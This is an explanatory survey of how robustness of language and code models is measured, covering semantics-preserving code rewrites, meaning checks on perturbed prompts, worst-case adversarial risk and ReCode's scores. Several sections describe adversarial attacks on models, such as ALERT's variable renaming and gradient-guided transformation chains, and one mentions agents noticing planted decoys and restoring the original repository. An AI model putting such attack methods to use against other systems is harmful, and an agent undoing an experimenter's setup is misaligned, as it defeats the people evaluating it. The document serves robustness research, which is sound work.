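Another way to measure distance is to use a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. In *ReCode*, a robustness benchmark for code generation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured an average similarity of 0.93 between original and changed task descriptions, but 0.21 between the function names `interperse` and `intErpErse`, which differ only in capitals. Maveli and colleagues tested similarity scores on pairs of programs designed to mislead: equivalent programs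 that look different, and non-equivalent ones that look alike. Scores from word overlap and from small neural models reached an average precision of 46 to 55 out of 100, where a random ranking would get about 43. So similarity can't define the perturbation set, though it can flag suspicious cases.

### Code that behaves the same

When a prompt contains code, such as a half-written function or a whole repository that an agent has to repair, there is a precise criterion for which changes to that code leave the task the same. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrite a repository's source code before an agent tries to fix a reported issue in it. They call two repositories observationally equivalent if, on every possible input, both return the same value or raise the same exception, and both have the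 same externally observable effects. If one halts, the other must halt too. A transformation is semantics-preserving if it produces an equivalent repository whenever its rules allow it to be applied. Because equivalence is transitive, any sequence of such transformations also preserves semantics.

The issue description and the tests stay as they were. The text of a correct patch may differ, because a patch has to match the lines it edits, but the repaired program must behave in the same way. The study has 14 transformations, and six of them resemble edits that a developer might make:

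| Transformation | What it does | Resembles a developer's edit |
|---|---|---|
| If Else Switcher | Negates a condition and swaps the two branches | Yes |
| For Loop Rewriting | Replaces a for loop with a while loop that fetches each item explicitly | Yes |
| And Condition Splitter | Turns `if A and B` into two nested conditions | Yes |
| Comparison Swapper | Turns `a < b` into `b > a` | Yes |
| Commutative Operand Permuter | Turns `a + b` into `b + a` | Yes |
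| Local Variable Renamer | Renames a local variable, to a synonym if possible | Yes |
| While Loop Unrolling | Writes out one pass of a while loop separately | No |
| Double Negation Injector | Puts `not not` before a condition | No |
| String Literal Splitter | Turns `"error"` into `"er" + "ror"` | No |
| If True Wrapper | Puts a block inside a condition that always holds | No |
| Try Except Injector | Wraps a block in a handler that passes on every error it catches | No |
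| Dead Code Injector | Inserts a block that can never run | No |
| Dead String Assignment | Stores a string from the issue description in a variable that nothing reads | No |
| Dead Method Injection | Adds a method with a name from the issue description and a body that can never run | No |

Most of these changes are usually safe in a short function, but in a repository, code far from the edited line can break them. For example, the rewritten for loop calls Python's built-in function `next`, but a module may define its own function called `next`, which the loop would call instead. Swapping the operands of `a + b` is safe or unsafe depending on their types. It is harmless for numbers, but `"ab" + "cd"` and `"cd" + "ab"` are different strings.

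The least obvious danger is reflection, where a program inspects its own structure. Python's `locals()` returns all the variables in a function, so even an unused variable adds an entry to the result. An extra method can likewise change how a class behaves if a framework inspects the class's contents. Such cases are rare, but a single variant of a repository can involve thousands of rewrites, so Mahmud and colleagues skip any place where they can't establish from the code that the rewrite is safe.

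They then tested the transformations on three Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total: SymPy for symbolic mathematics, sqlfluff for checking database queries, and xarray for labeled arrays. They applied one transformation at a time, wherever its rules allowed, and compared each test's result with its result on the original code, a form of differential testing. No test result changed under any of the 14 transformations. Before giving a variant to an agent, they also ran the tests for that issue and discarded the variant if any result had changed.

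That is strong evidence, but as they acknowledge, it covers only behavior that the tests exercise. A complete check is impossible, because no algorithm can decide whether any two arbitrary programs are equivalent. For example, the Comparison Swapper's stated conditions exclude chained comparisons such as `a < b < c`, but not operands with side effects. In `next(it) < next(it)`, each call takes the next item from a sequence, so the code checks whether the first item is smaller than the second. The swapped version, `next(it) > next(it)`, checks whether the first is larger. Few programmers write such a line, and a test suite without one would not expose the problem.

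### Checking changes to natural language

Two English prompts cannot be tested for equivalence by running them on the same input, as two programs can. The nearest substitute is to check that the reference answer stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation framework that applies typos, paraphrases and other changes to existing benchmarks, counts a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt keeps the information needed to reach it. The second condition is needed because different questions can have the same answer, as "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 1 + 3?" do.

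When the prompt for a programming task is changed, checking that the reference solution is still correct is not enough to show that the task is the same. The change must also not make correct any programs that were incorrect under the original prompt. Suppose someone shortens the opening request to "return a number smaller than the maximum, or None if there isn't one." The reference program still satisfies the request, but so does a program that returns the smallest number in the list whenever that number is below the maximum. That program would fail the original tests.

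Somebody has to judge whether a change meets these conditions. For ReCode, Wang and colleagues had five Python programmers rate 150 pairs of original and changed prompts. A pair scored 1 if the change preserved the meaning exactly, 0.5 if it altered the meaning slightly and 0 if it altered it totally. The average rating was 0.92, and for 90% of the pairs at least three of the five programmers chose 1. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for prompts from HumanEval and 0.46 for prompts from MBPP, another set of short Python problems. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

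ReCode has over 30 types of change, so 150 pairs allow about five for each type, too few to show which types cause the problem. Replacing words with synonyms is a likely cause. In one ReCode example, a request for words that "are at least 4 characters long in a string" becomes one for words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". ReCode's prompts also include example inputs and outputs, which help a reader recover the meaning, but a study that gives only a description lacks that help.

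A 10% rate of doubtful prompts is often tolerable when a study averages its results, but it is much more damaging when the study counts only the worst result among several versions of each task. If each version independently has a 10% chance of altering the task, then with five versions about 41% of tasks ($1 - 0.9^5$) include at least one altered version.

Judge models make larger checks practical. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 2,400 pairs from six of their eight benchmarks, covering the four types of change most likely to do damage: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. The judge found only five failures, or 0.2%. In these, the change affected a word or symbol that carries the logic of the question, for example by breaking up "greater than" or deleting the "of" that relates two quantities. Programming prompts contain many such expressions.

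Three experts also labeled 35 pairs for each combination of benchmark and change. They agreed with one another 89% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.2%. If the experts saw a similar mix of pairs, the judge accepted nearly all of them, so the 6% disagreement means the experts rejected about 6%. The true failure rate could well be several percent, although the experts' sample may have contained more doubtful cases.

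Both checks also have the weakness that the judge or annotator sees the original next to the changed version. A garbled sentence is much easier to understand once you know what it was meant to say, and the model under test is given only the changed version. A stricter check would be to show programmers only the changed prompt, have them write the function, and run the original tests on the result. This takes more work than a rating, but a small sample would probably reveal more than thousands of side-by-side comparisons.

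Paraphrases need particular care because they can read well even when they change the task. GPT-4o both wrote Brittlebench's paraphrases and judged their quality, so it could have missed its own misreadings. Three human experts also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. But a fluent paraphrase that changes "at least four" to "more than four" might still earn a 4, even though it would require a different program.

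### Changes that people would actually make

A change can leave the task the same and still be one that nobody would make. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) argue that changes to code should also be natural. They distinguish operational semantics, what code does when a machine runs it, from natural semantics, what its names and style convey to a human reader. In their example, a short C function checks whether a variable called `buffer` is empty, and an earlier attack method renamed the variable `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The function still works, but the new name suggests something unrelated.

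ALERT attacks code models by renaming variables, and in one example it chose the name `queue`. It hides each part of a variable name, has a language model propose replacements that suit the surrounding code, and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the original's. It then searches the remaining names for one that makes the target model err. People rated ALERT's examples 3.95 on average and an earlier method's 2.18, on a scale from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). ALERT still succeeded against CodeBERT, an early code model, in 54% of cases on detecting vulnerabilities, 28% on recognizing equivalent code and 36% on identifying a program's author.

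The same edit can be harmless for one task and relevant to another. Renaming a local variable doesn't affect whether code is vulnerable, because that depends on what the code does. But a programmer's choice of names is evidence of who wrote the program, and renaming destroys some of that evidence. A change in the model's answer may then be reasonable, so authorship attribution is a questionable task for testing robustness to renaming.

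Whether changes are natural can affect a study's conclusions. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) reports that including unnatural transformations inflates the measured changes in predictions and performance, and considerably alters how robust the repair techniques look relative to one another. Unnatural code can also defeat the purpose of an experiment. When Mahmud and colleagues planted decoys in too many files, agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original repository.

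In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) let practitioners decide which changes to the wording of a request are natural. They compiled 25 categories of change from 43 papers and their own experience, then surveyed people who use language models to write code. They kept the 18 categories that a majority of the 52 qualified respondents thought could occur in practice, and added the three combinations that respondents mentioned most often. In one of their examples, a request to count the distinct characters in a string, ignoring case, has one word repeated and ends "does it it consist of". The model StarCoder solved the original but ignored the instruction about case when the word was repeated.

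Chen and colleagues also inspected the prompts that their software generated. On HumanEval, 94.0% showed the intended type of change and 86.6% looked natural; on MBPP the figures were 96.7% and 91.8%. The 94.0% and 96.7% figures measure only whether the software made the right kind of edit, not whether the prompt kept its meaning. The survey established which changes people consider possible, but not how often they happen. Estimating how a model performs for typical users also requires those frequencies, and real logs are a better source for them.

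People disagree more about naturalness than about meaning. ReCode's annotators gave the original prompts 0.92 out of 1 for naturalness and the changed ones 0.75 to 0.80, with typos causing most of the drop. Their agreement on the changed prompts was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa. Prompts must be natural to support a claim about ordinary users. Naturalness matters less in security research, since an attacker may not care how odd the input looks, and someone studying how a model works may want strange inputs because they isolate one feature.

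### Requests that leave something out

Writing less is the most natural way to change a prompt, but it often changes the task too. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with the issue descriptions in two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They found that 88% of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with incidental details such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. A benchmark issue may explain how to reproduce a bug and what should happen instead, whereas a real user might write just "this crashes on empty input, fix it."

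One study divided each of 381 benchmark issues into types of information, such as the observed failure, the desired behavior and the steps to reproduce the bug. The researchers could then remove one type at a time, or rewrite the text in a casual style while keeping all the information. The hidden tests stayed the same. With realistic requests, the share of issues resolved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models.

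The controlled comparisons suggest that this result reflects missing information more than sensitivity to wording. For four of the models, Kim and colleagues changed only the style. Success on bug fixes didn't change on average, success on feature requests fell by 1.8 points, and none of the eight individual comparisons was statistically significant. Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and incidental information from bug reports lowered success by another 1.8 points in total. Then removing the desired behavior lowered it by 8.0 points, and this loss was significant for all four models.

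The reason is probably that a bug report without the desired behavior no longer determines the answer. Take the user whose program crashes on empty input. The repaired function could return None, return 0 or raise a clear error. In the notation for sets of correct programs, the shorter request $x'$ allows more than the original $x$:

$$C(x) \subsetneq C(x').$$

However, the tests still accept only programs in $C(x)$. If an agent chooses at random among three equally sensible repairs and the tests accept only one, it fails two times out of three without misreading anything. The results for feature requests fit this explanation. Their problem statements already describe what the new feature should do, and cutting the requests down to those statements did less harm.

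RealSWE's drop therefore mainly measures how agents handle underspecification, where a request leaves part of the task open, rather than instability under equivalent wordings. The result still matters because users do write underspecified requests. Some of the failures are also real shortcomings, since a capable agent can often work out the intended behavior from the rest of the repository. But the tests can't distinguish an agent that overlooked such clues from one that made a reasonable choice where there were none. The agents also couldn't ask the user, which is often the best response to an incomplete request.

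### Increasing the severity step by step

Between a harmless typo and a missing requirement lies a gray area, and a study can explore it by strengthening the changes gradually. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, did this for 100 grade-school math problems. The framework has seven families of change, including paraphrases, typos, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, each with five levels. For most families, the level depends on how much the text has changed. With $M$ for the number of matching characters and $T$ for the combined length of the two texts, the severity is

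$$1 - \frac{2M}{T}.$$

A language model wrote the changed problems, but the severity of its changes didn't always match the instructions. Golsefid therefore sorted the problems by measured rather than requested severity, so a problem written for level 3 that measured as level 2 went into level 2. Of the 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed automatic checks of the numbers and the meaning. The rest would have contaminated the results or at least raised doubts about them.

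Severity in this sense measures how much the text changes on the surface. Changing the 2 to a 3 in "Return the 2 largest numbers in the list." has a severity of only 0.02, although it changes the task. The meaning checks therefore have to detect such changes. One of these checks only requires the new text to imply the original, so it detects lost information better than added information. For example, changing "return the largest number that meets some condition" to "return the largest even number" satisfies this check, although the new request is narrower.

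For each family, Golsefid reports a Collapse Point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. The two strongest of the four models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no such point for paraphrases, typos, formatting or added text. GPT-4o mini reached it at the first level of irrelevant sentences. All four models reached it under conflicting instructions, but those results are harder to interpret because, at the third of the five levels, the added text can tell the model to disregard what came before. Golsefid still counts the original answer as correct, but a user who writes "ignore that" may have changed the task.

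One family of changes deliberately changes the task by making the problem unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary number. The correct response is then to decline or to point out the flaw. The models did this for 92–95% of the problems with missing information, but three of the four did so for only 7–8% of the problems with an impossible premise and mostly calculated a number for the rest. All the impossible premises are at level 5, which largely explains why o4-mini's overall accuracy drops from 0.98 on the original problems to 0.65 at that level. Combining answerable and unanswerable problems in a single curve can therefore make a model look sensitive to heavy rewording when it is mainly failing to notice flawed questions.

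A similar ladder for the opening task might look like this:

| Level | Request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Return the largest number strictly smaller than the maximum, or None if there isn't one. | A program that passes the original tests |
| 1 | Retrun the largest numbr strictly smaler than the maximum, or None if there isnt one. | The same |
| 2 | Second-largest distinct number, None if there isn't one. | The same |
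| 3 | Second-largest number. | A program that fits either reading of duplicates, or a question |
| 4 | Return the right number. | A question |

The original tests are valid up to level 2. At level 3, a program that returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3 could reasonably be considered correct, and scoring it as a failure would confuse ambiguity with instability. To find where the tests stop being valid for a real benchmark, a researcher could give each level to several programmers who haven't seen the other levels. The tests stop being valid at the level where the programmers' solutions start to disagree on the original test inputs.

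## Worst-case definitions

Once a researcher has chosen a comparison and a perturbation set, each task has one result for every allowed change. A worst-case definition counts only the worst of these results. A model that solves a task under 49 wordings and fails under the fiftieth gets no credit for that task.

### The most damaging change to each input

The standard formula comes from research on attacks against image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define it as the expected maximum loss over the allowed changes, where a loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. With $S(x)$ for the perturbation set of an input $x$, $y$ for the correct answer and $D$ for the distribution of tasks, it is

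$$R_{\text{adv}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(h(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this quantity adversarial risk. If the loss is 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, adversarial risk is the share of tasks that the model fails under at least one allowed wording. The formula uses the corrupted-instance criterion, so it assumes that the changes preserve the task.

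The maximum stands inside the expectation. The formula therefore finds a separate worst wording for each task and then averages over tasks. Taking the maximum over tasks as well would give the largest loss on any input whatsoever, and a single failure in a benchmark of a thousand tasks would then give a model the worst possible score. Taking the average first and the maximum afterwards gives the score of the worst single template for the whole dataset, which can look very different, as in this invented case:

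| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| Template B | Fail | Pass | 50% |

The worst template scores 50%, the same as the best, so the dataset-level figure shows no effect from the choice of template. The adversarial risk is 1, because neither task passes under both templates. As with the drop in accuracy and the flip rate, the dataset-level figure suits someone choosing a template for a whole batch, and the per-task figure suits a user with a single request.

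Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much the dataset-level view misses. For each dataset, the thesis compares the gap between the best and worst template overall with the average gap between the best and worst template for each example. The overall gap can't be larger than the per-example one. The share that disappears is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap for the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap per example}},$$

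which is 1 in the invented case. Over 11 language-understanding datasets and four small Llama and Qwen models, $\rho$ averaged 54%. It was only 15% on one dataset, HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every example. It was also lower for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one (41% against 66%), though the two Llama models barely differed. A study that reports only its worst template has probably missed about half of the variation that a user with one request would face, at least for models of this size.

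### How far an input must move

Another form of the definition asks how large a change has to be before the model fails. Diochnos and colleagues define robustness as the expected distance from an input to the nearest error:

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\inf\{\,r : \exists\, x' \in B_r(x),\ h(x') \neq c(x')\,\}\Big].$$

Suppose the smallest numbers of edits that make a model fail four tasks are 0, 1, 3 and 8, where 0 means that it already fails the original. The average of these distances is 3. If the perturbation set allows up to two edits, the adversarial risk is 50%. A second model that needs three edits on every task has the same average distance, but its adversarial risk at two edits is zero. The average therefore doesn't determine the risk, but the full list of distances gives it for any edit limit.

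Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, point out that such scores depend heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. Some inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes, where even a perfect classifier must change its answer. Removing one example can completely change the smallest distance in a dataset. The average is steadier, but it still falls if the sample contains many borderline cases. They propose dividing each distance by a measure of how easy that input is for the classifier. In the simplest case, logistic regression with two classes, this ratio is the same for every correctly classified input, so the choice of sample no longer matters. For deep networks, the relation holds only approximately.

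Even when a classifier has a low error rate, the average distance from an input to the nearest error can be small. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for any classifier that is wrong on 1% of uniformly random 10,000-bit strings, flipping about 117 bits on average (about 1.2% of the input) is enough to reach an error. The proof assumes random bits as inputs, so it doesn't carry over directly to prompts.

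Choosing a unit of distance for prompts is difficult because the number of edits doesn't reliably show whether the task has changed. Golsefid's Collapse Point measures this distance for a whole dataset, in severity levels. Code has a more natural unit, the number of meaning-preserving transformations.

### What the definition promises and what a search can show

If the maximum loss for an input is small, then no allowed change makes the model fail on that input. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a guarantee. It covers changes that nobody has tried, and it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model. It also requires no estimate of how often each change occurs in practice. But it covers only changes in the perturbation set, so a model that is safe against every listed typo may still fail on a paraphrase. Because the formula averages over tasks, an adversarial risk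 of 5% means that the guarantee does not hold for one task in twenty.

To confirm the guarantee, someone has to find the maximum. That is easy if the perturbation set consists of ten templates, because the tester can run them all. The set of all faithful paraphrases is far too large for this, as is the set of slightly altered images, so researchers search for damaging changes instead. Whatever version $f(x)$ a search finds, it is only one member of the set, and so

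$$L\big(h(f(x)),\,y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(h(x'),\,y\big).$$

The measured risk is therefore a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, and the measured worst-case accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary test error, which is equally likely to be too high or too low on a random sample. A search can only overestimate the model's robustness, and only a better search corrects this error, however many inputs are tested.

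Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and it can be far too high. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the loss. A defense can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs on which the model fails. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defenses with a method that doesn't need the gradient. It makes small random changes in opposite directions and uses the difference in loss to choose the next change. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for one defense, from 75% to 0% for another, and from 36% to below 1% for a third. The exception was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains the model on the most damaging versions of its inputs that a search can find. Its upper bound stayed at 47%.

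Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defense, and they blamed much of this on the difficulty of evaluating defenses. Repeating the search for a worst-case perturbation from many starting points helps somewhat. Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly equal, which suggests that more restarts of the same method would find little. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

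A single wording that preserves the task and reliably makes the model fail is enough to disprove a claim of worst-case robustness. Success on a thousand wordings doesn't prove the claim, because the model could still fail on a wording that wasn't tested.

### Chains of program transformations

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, applied the same idea to code. They define a $k$-adversary as a procedure that may apply a chain of $k$ transformations to a program, each of which leaves the program's behavior unchanged, and that picks the most damaging chain:

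$$\max_{q \in Q^k} L\big(h(q(x)),\,y\big).$$

Here $Q^k$ contains all chains of length $k$, and each chain specifies details such as a variable's new name. In practice, the adversary keeps the original program if no chain does more damage.

The study used eight transformations, such as renaming a variable, adding code that never runs, inserting a print statement and wrapping a method in an error handler. Two neural networks had to predict a method's name from its body. In one example, the network code2seq correctly identified a method that finds the index of a target value, but after someone added logging statements it predicted the name `search`. (Strictly, a print statement does change what a program outputs, so it would fail the test of observational equivalence that Mahmud and colleagues apply. It doesn't change which name suits the method.)

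Finding the worst chain is hard. Eight transformations give $8^5 = 32{,}768$ chains of length five, before counting the choices of new names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. Their practical method goes through the chains one by one, leaving a blank wherever a name or string is needed, and then uses the gradient to choose a damaging word for each blank. For chains of length five, it tries only a random sample.

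The results depended heavily on the quality of the search. Wrapping the method in an error handler lowered one network's F1 score by 2.5 points when the handler's variable name was chosen at random, and by 9.4 points when it was chosen using the gradient. A single well-chosen transformation often did more damage than a chain of five with random names. Most prompt perturbation studies generate their changes at random, so their worst results may be much milder than those a targeted search would find.

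Ramakrishnan and colleagues also trained networks against the adversary. Searching through long chains at every training step would take far too long, so they trained against single transformations ($k=1$) and tested against five. These are the F1 scores of the simpler network, seq2seq, on one Java dataset:

| Training | Unchanged code | One transformation | Five transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
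| Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Against single transformations | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

Training against the weak adversary gave considerable protection against the strong one. Part of the improvement came from a better network overall, since the score on unchanged code also rose. Most of the gain did not depend on the adversarial search, since training with randomly filled blanks on the same dataset raised the score under one transformation to 30.1. Across the four datasets, adversarial training raised seq2seq's score under a single transformation by 8.7 to 16.0 points, but code2seq's by only 2.8 to 7.9. The five-step attack tried only some of the chains, so 29.7 is an upper bound on the worst-case score, and a different search might lower it.

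### ReCode's three scores

With ReCode, Wang and colleagues extended worst-case scoring to models that write whole functions. For each type of change, ReCode makes $s$ random versions of a prompt, normally with $s=5$, and counts a model as robust on that prompt only if it writes a correct program for all $s$ versions. This is a sampled worst case, meaning the worst result among a fixed number of random draws. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use feedback from the model because they take a lot of computation and tend to produce unnatural prompts. Researchers still use the benchmark's scores, although the models tested in 2022 are obsolete.

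Robust Pass extends pass@k. The model writes $n$ programs for each of the $s$ versions of a prompt $x$. The first program for every version forms one group, the second program for every version forms another, and so on. With $rc_s(x)$ for the number of groups in which all $s$ programs pass,

$$RP_s@k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \binom{n-rc_s(x)}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Robust Drop expresses the loss relative to the score on the original prompts:

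$$RD_s@k = \frac{\text{Pass@}k - RP_s@k}{\text{Pass@}k}.$$

Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. With one program per prompt and $N$ tasks,

$$RR_s@1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N},$$

where $RC_s^{[-]}$ is the number of tasks that the model solves originally but fails under at least one version, and $RC_s^{[+]}$ is the number that it fails originally but solves under at least one. The score is thus the share of tasks with at least one changed verdict, and for $s=1$ it is the flip rate. For several programs per prompt, the counts become $rc_s^{[-]}(x)$ and $rc_s^{[+]}(x)$, the numbers of such changes among the $n$ programs for a task, and the formula becomes

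$$RR_s@k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[2 - \binom{n-rc_s^{[-]}(x)}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-rc_s^{[+]}(x)}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The three scores can disagree about which of two models is more robust. Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of the model CodeGen-mono, with 2 and 16 billion parameters, on changes to the task descriptions (docstrings) in HumanEval. The benchmark has 164 tasks, so the published percentages convert into whole tasks:

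| | CodeGen-mono 2B | CodeGen-mono 16B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with the original prompt | 38 | 50 |
| Tasks solved under every rewording | 20 | 21 |
| Tasks with at least one changed verdict | 34 | 58 |
| Robust Pass (higher is better) | 0.122 | 0.128 |
| Robust Drop (lower is better) | 47.4% | 58.0% |
| Robust Relative (lower is better) | 20.7% | 35.4% |

With the original prompts, the larger model solved 50 tasks and the smaller one solved 38. Robust Pass counts only the tasks a model solved under every rewording, which puts the larger model ahead by one task. Robust Drop compares that count with the number of tasks originally solved. The larger model lost 29 of its 50 and the smaller one lost 18 of its 38, so the smaller model does better on this measure. Robust Relative also counts the tasks that a model solved only after a rewording. If every task solved under all rewordings was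 also solved originally, which is likely, the larger model solved 29 tasks only after a rewording and the smaller one solved 16.

The same pattern appeared on MBPP, where the larger model had the better Robust Pass (0.163 against 0.137) but the worse Robust Drop (59.9% against 57.0%) and Robust Relative (46.7% against 36.9%). Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be overfitting. A simpler explanation is that the larger model can solve more tasks only some of the time, whereas the smaller one fails those tasks under every wording and so counts as stable on them. A fairer test of stability would compare the two models' losses on the tasks that both solve with the original prompt. For someone who needs a program that works however the request is worded, Robust Pass is the relevant metric, and the larger model scores better on it.

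Robust Drop can be negative, as noted in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), which uses ReCode's scores with $s=5$. The original prompt isn't one of the $s$ versions, so a model may fail the original and solve all five rewordings. Weiss and colleagues use Robust Pass to evaluate their C-to-Rust translation system. When the system returned compiler errors and failed comparisons to the model for repair, the differences in robustness between the three tested models shrank. A worst-case score for a model that answers once may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's robustness inside a system that checks its work.

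### More samples, lower scores

A sampled worst case depends on the number of samples. If a model succeeds on each wording independently with probability $p$, it succeeds on all $s$ wordings with probability $p^s$. For $p=0.9$, this is 59% when $s=5$ and 35% when $s=10$. The model is the same in both cases, so a Robust Pass score with $s=5$ is not comparable with one for $s=10$.

The calculation holds even if wording has no effect. A model that samples its answers at random and solves a task 90% of the time under every wording also passes all five attempts only 59% of the time, although its chance of success under the worst wording is still 90%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by having the models always take the most probable next token, but researchers who sample several programs per prompt still face it.

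In practice the score doesn't fall to zero as $s$ grows, because some tasks are easy under any wording. Suppose a model always solves half of its tasks and solves the rest with probability 0.8 on each wording. Its average success rate is again 90%, but it solves only 66% of tasks on all five wordings and 55% on all ten, and this score can't fall below 50%. Wang and colleagues saw the score level off as they raised $s$ from 1 to 10, and recommended five as a compromise between computation and severity. But the score can level off before the search has found the worst case. If one wording in a hundred makes the model fail, five random draws will include a failure only about 5% of the time, and ten draws about 10%.

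ReCode's published category scores are far stricter than a worst case over $s=5$ versions. To count as robust to docstring changes, a model has to succeed on five versions for each of ten types of change, or 50 prompts. Three of the types are not random, so their five versions are identical and at most 38 of the 50 prompts are distinct. If a model succeeded on each distinct prompt independently with 90% probability, it would pass all 38 less than 2% of the time. Even at 99%, it would do so only 68% of the time. Using so many versions also makes it more likely that a garbled prompt determines the result.

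The number of distinct texts also differs between categories. Five of the six formatting changes involve no randomness, which leaves at most 10 distinct versions. Models may look more robust to formatting than to rewording partly because they had fewer chances to fail. ReCode's finding that models were least robust to changes in code syntax is safer, because that category produced the largest drops even though it had at most 26 distinct versions, fewer than the docstrings.

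Wang and colleagues also increased $k$, the number of programs per prompt, for a single rewording. Robust Drop stayed about the same, but Robust Relative rose because more attempts give more opportunities for a verdict to change.

### The worst wording of a single request

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies worst cases for ordinary chatbot requests, such as writing a story or a customer-service reply. Its benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, has ten paraphrases of each request. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked and revised them for meaning and fluency. A judge model estimates the probability that each answer is better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. The worst score is the lowest of these probabilities across the original request and its ten paraphrases, averaged over all requests, so it has the same structure as adversarial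 risk.

| Model | Original | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.5 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |

The largest Llama model scored between 9.4 and 54.9 depending on the prompt's wording. The ranking of the models also depends on which score is compared. Llama is ahead of Gemma on the original and worst prompts but behind it on the average and the best. Larger Llama and Gemma models had better average scores than smaller models in the same family, but their scores varied just as much or more across prompts.

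These worst scores also depend on the number of prompts. Cao and colleagues recalculated Llama's worst score for every possible subset of the eleven prompts. It averaged 29.2 with one prompt, 21.0 with two, 14.0 with five, 9.9 with ten and 9.4 with all eleven. They conclude that ten paraphrases are enough, but the eleventh prompt still lowered the score by more than 5%, so a twelfth would probably have lowered it further. If the answers or the judge's scores vary from run to run, part of the gap between best and worst would appear even with eleven identical prompts.

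Different models had different worst prompts. All seven models shared the same worst prompt for almost no requests. The two Gemma models shared one for 13% of requests, barely more than the 9% expected by chance if two unrelated models were tested on eleven prompts. The three Llama models shared one for only 2%, compared with 0.8% expected by chance for three unrelated models.

Cao and colleagues also compared how the models ranked all eleven prompts, using Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. $W$ was 0.24 for all seven models, 0.44 for the Llama family and 0.55 for the Gemma family, and they call the agreement within families moderate. But the expected value of $W$ for $m$ models with unrelated rankings is $1/m$, so small groups tend to score higher. The average correlation between pairs of models, $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, corrects for this. It is 0.11 for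 all seven models, 0.16 for Llama and 0.10 for Gemma, so agreement was weak in all three groups and belonging to the same family made little difference.

A benchmark therefore can't rely on a fixed list of difficult wordings, because wordings that lower one model's performance may not affect another's. Each model needs its own search. Low agreement between models would also result if chance determined which prompt was worst. Running the same model twice and checking whether its worst prompt stays the same would help separate these explanations.

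Information from the model didn't make its worst prompt predictable either. The probability the model assigned to a prompt's text had no consistent relation to the quality of the answer, and a small network trained on the model's internal representations did little better than guessing. When Cao and colleagues asked four of the models to choose between their own best and worst prompts, the models chose correctly 50% to 59% of the time.

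One remedy was to average the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven prompts and generate a single answer from the result. This did raise the worst score, from 9.4 to 31.4 for the largest Llama model, but partly because using one answer for all wordings makes the worst, average and best scores equal. It also multiplies the computation needed, and it lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 24.0 to 17.3.

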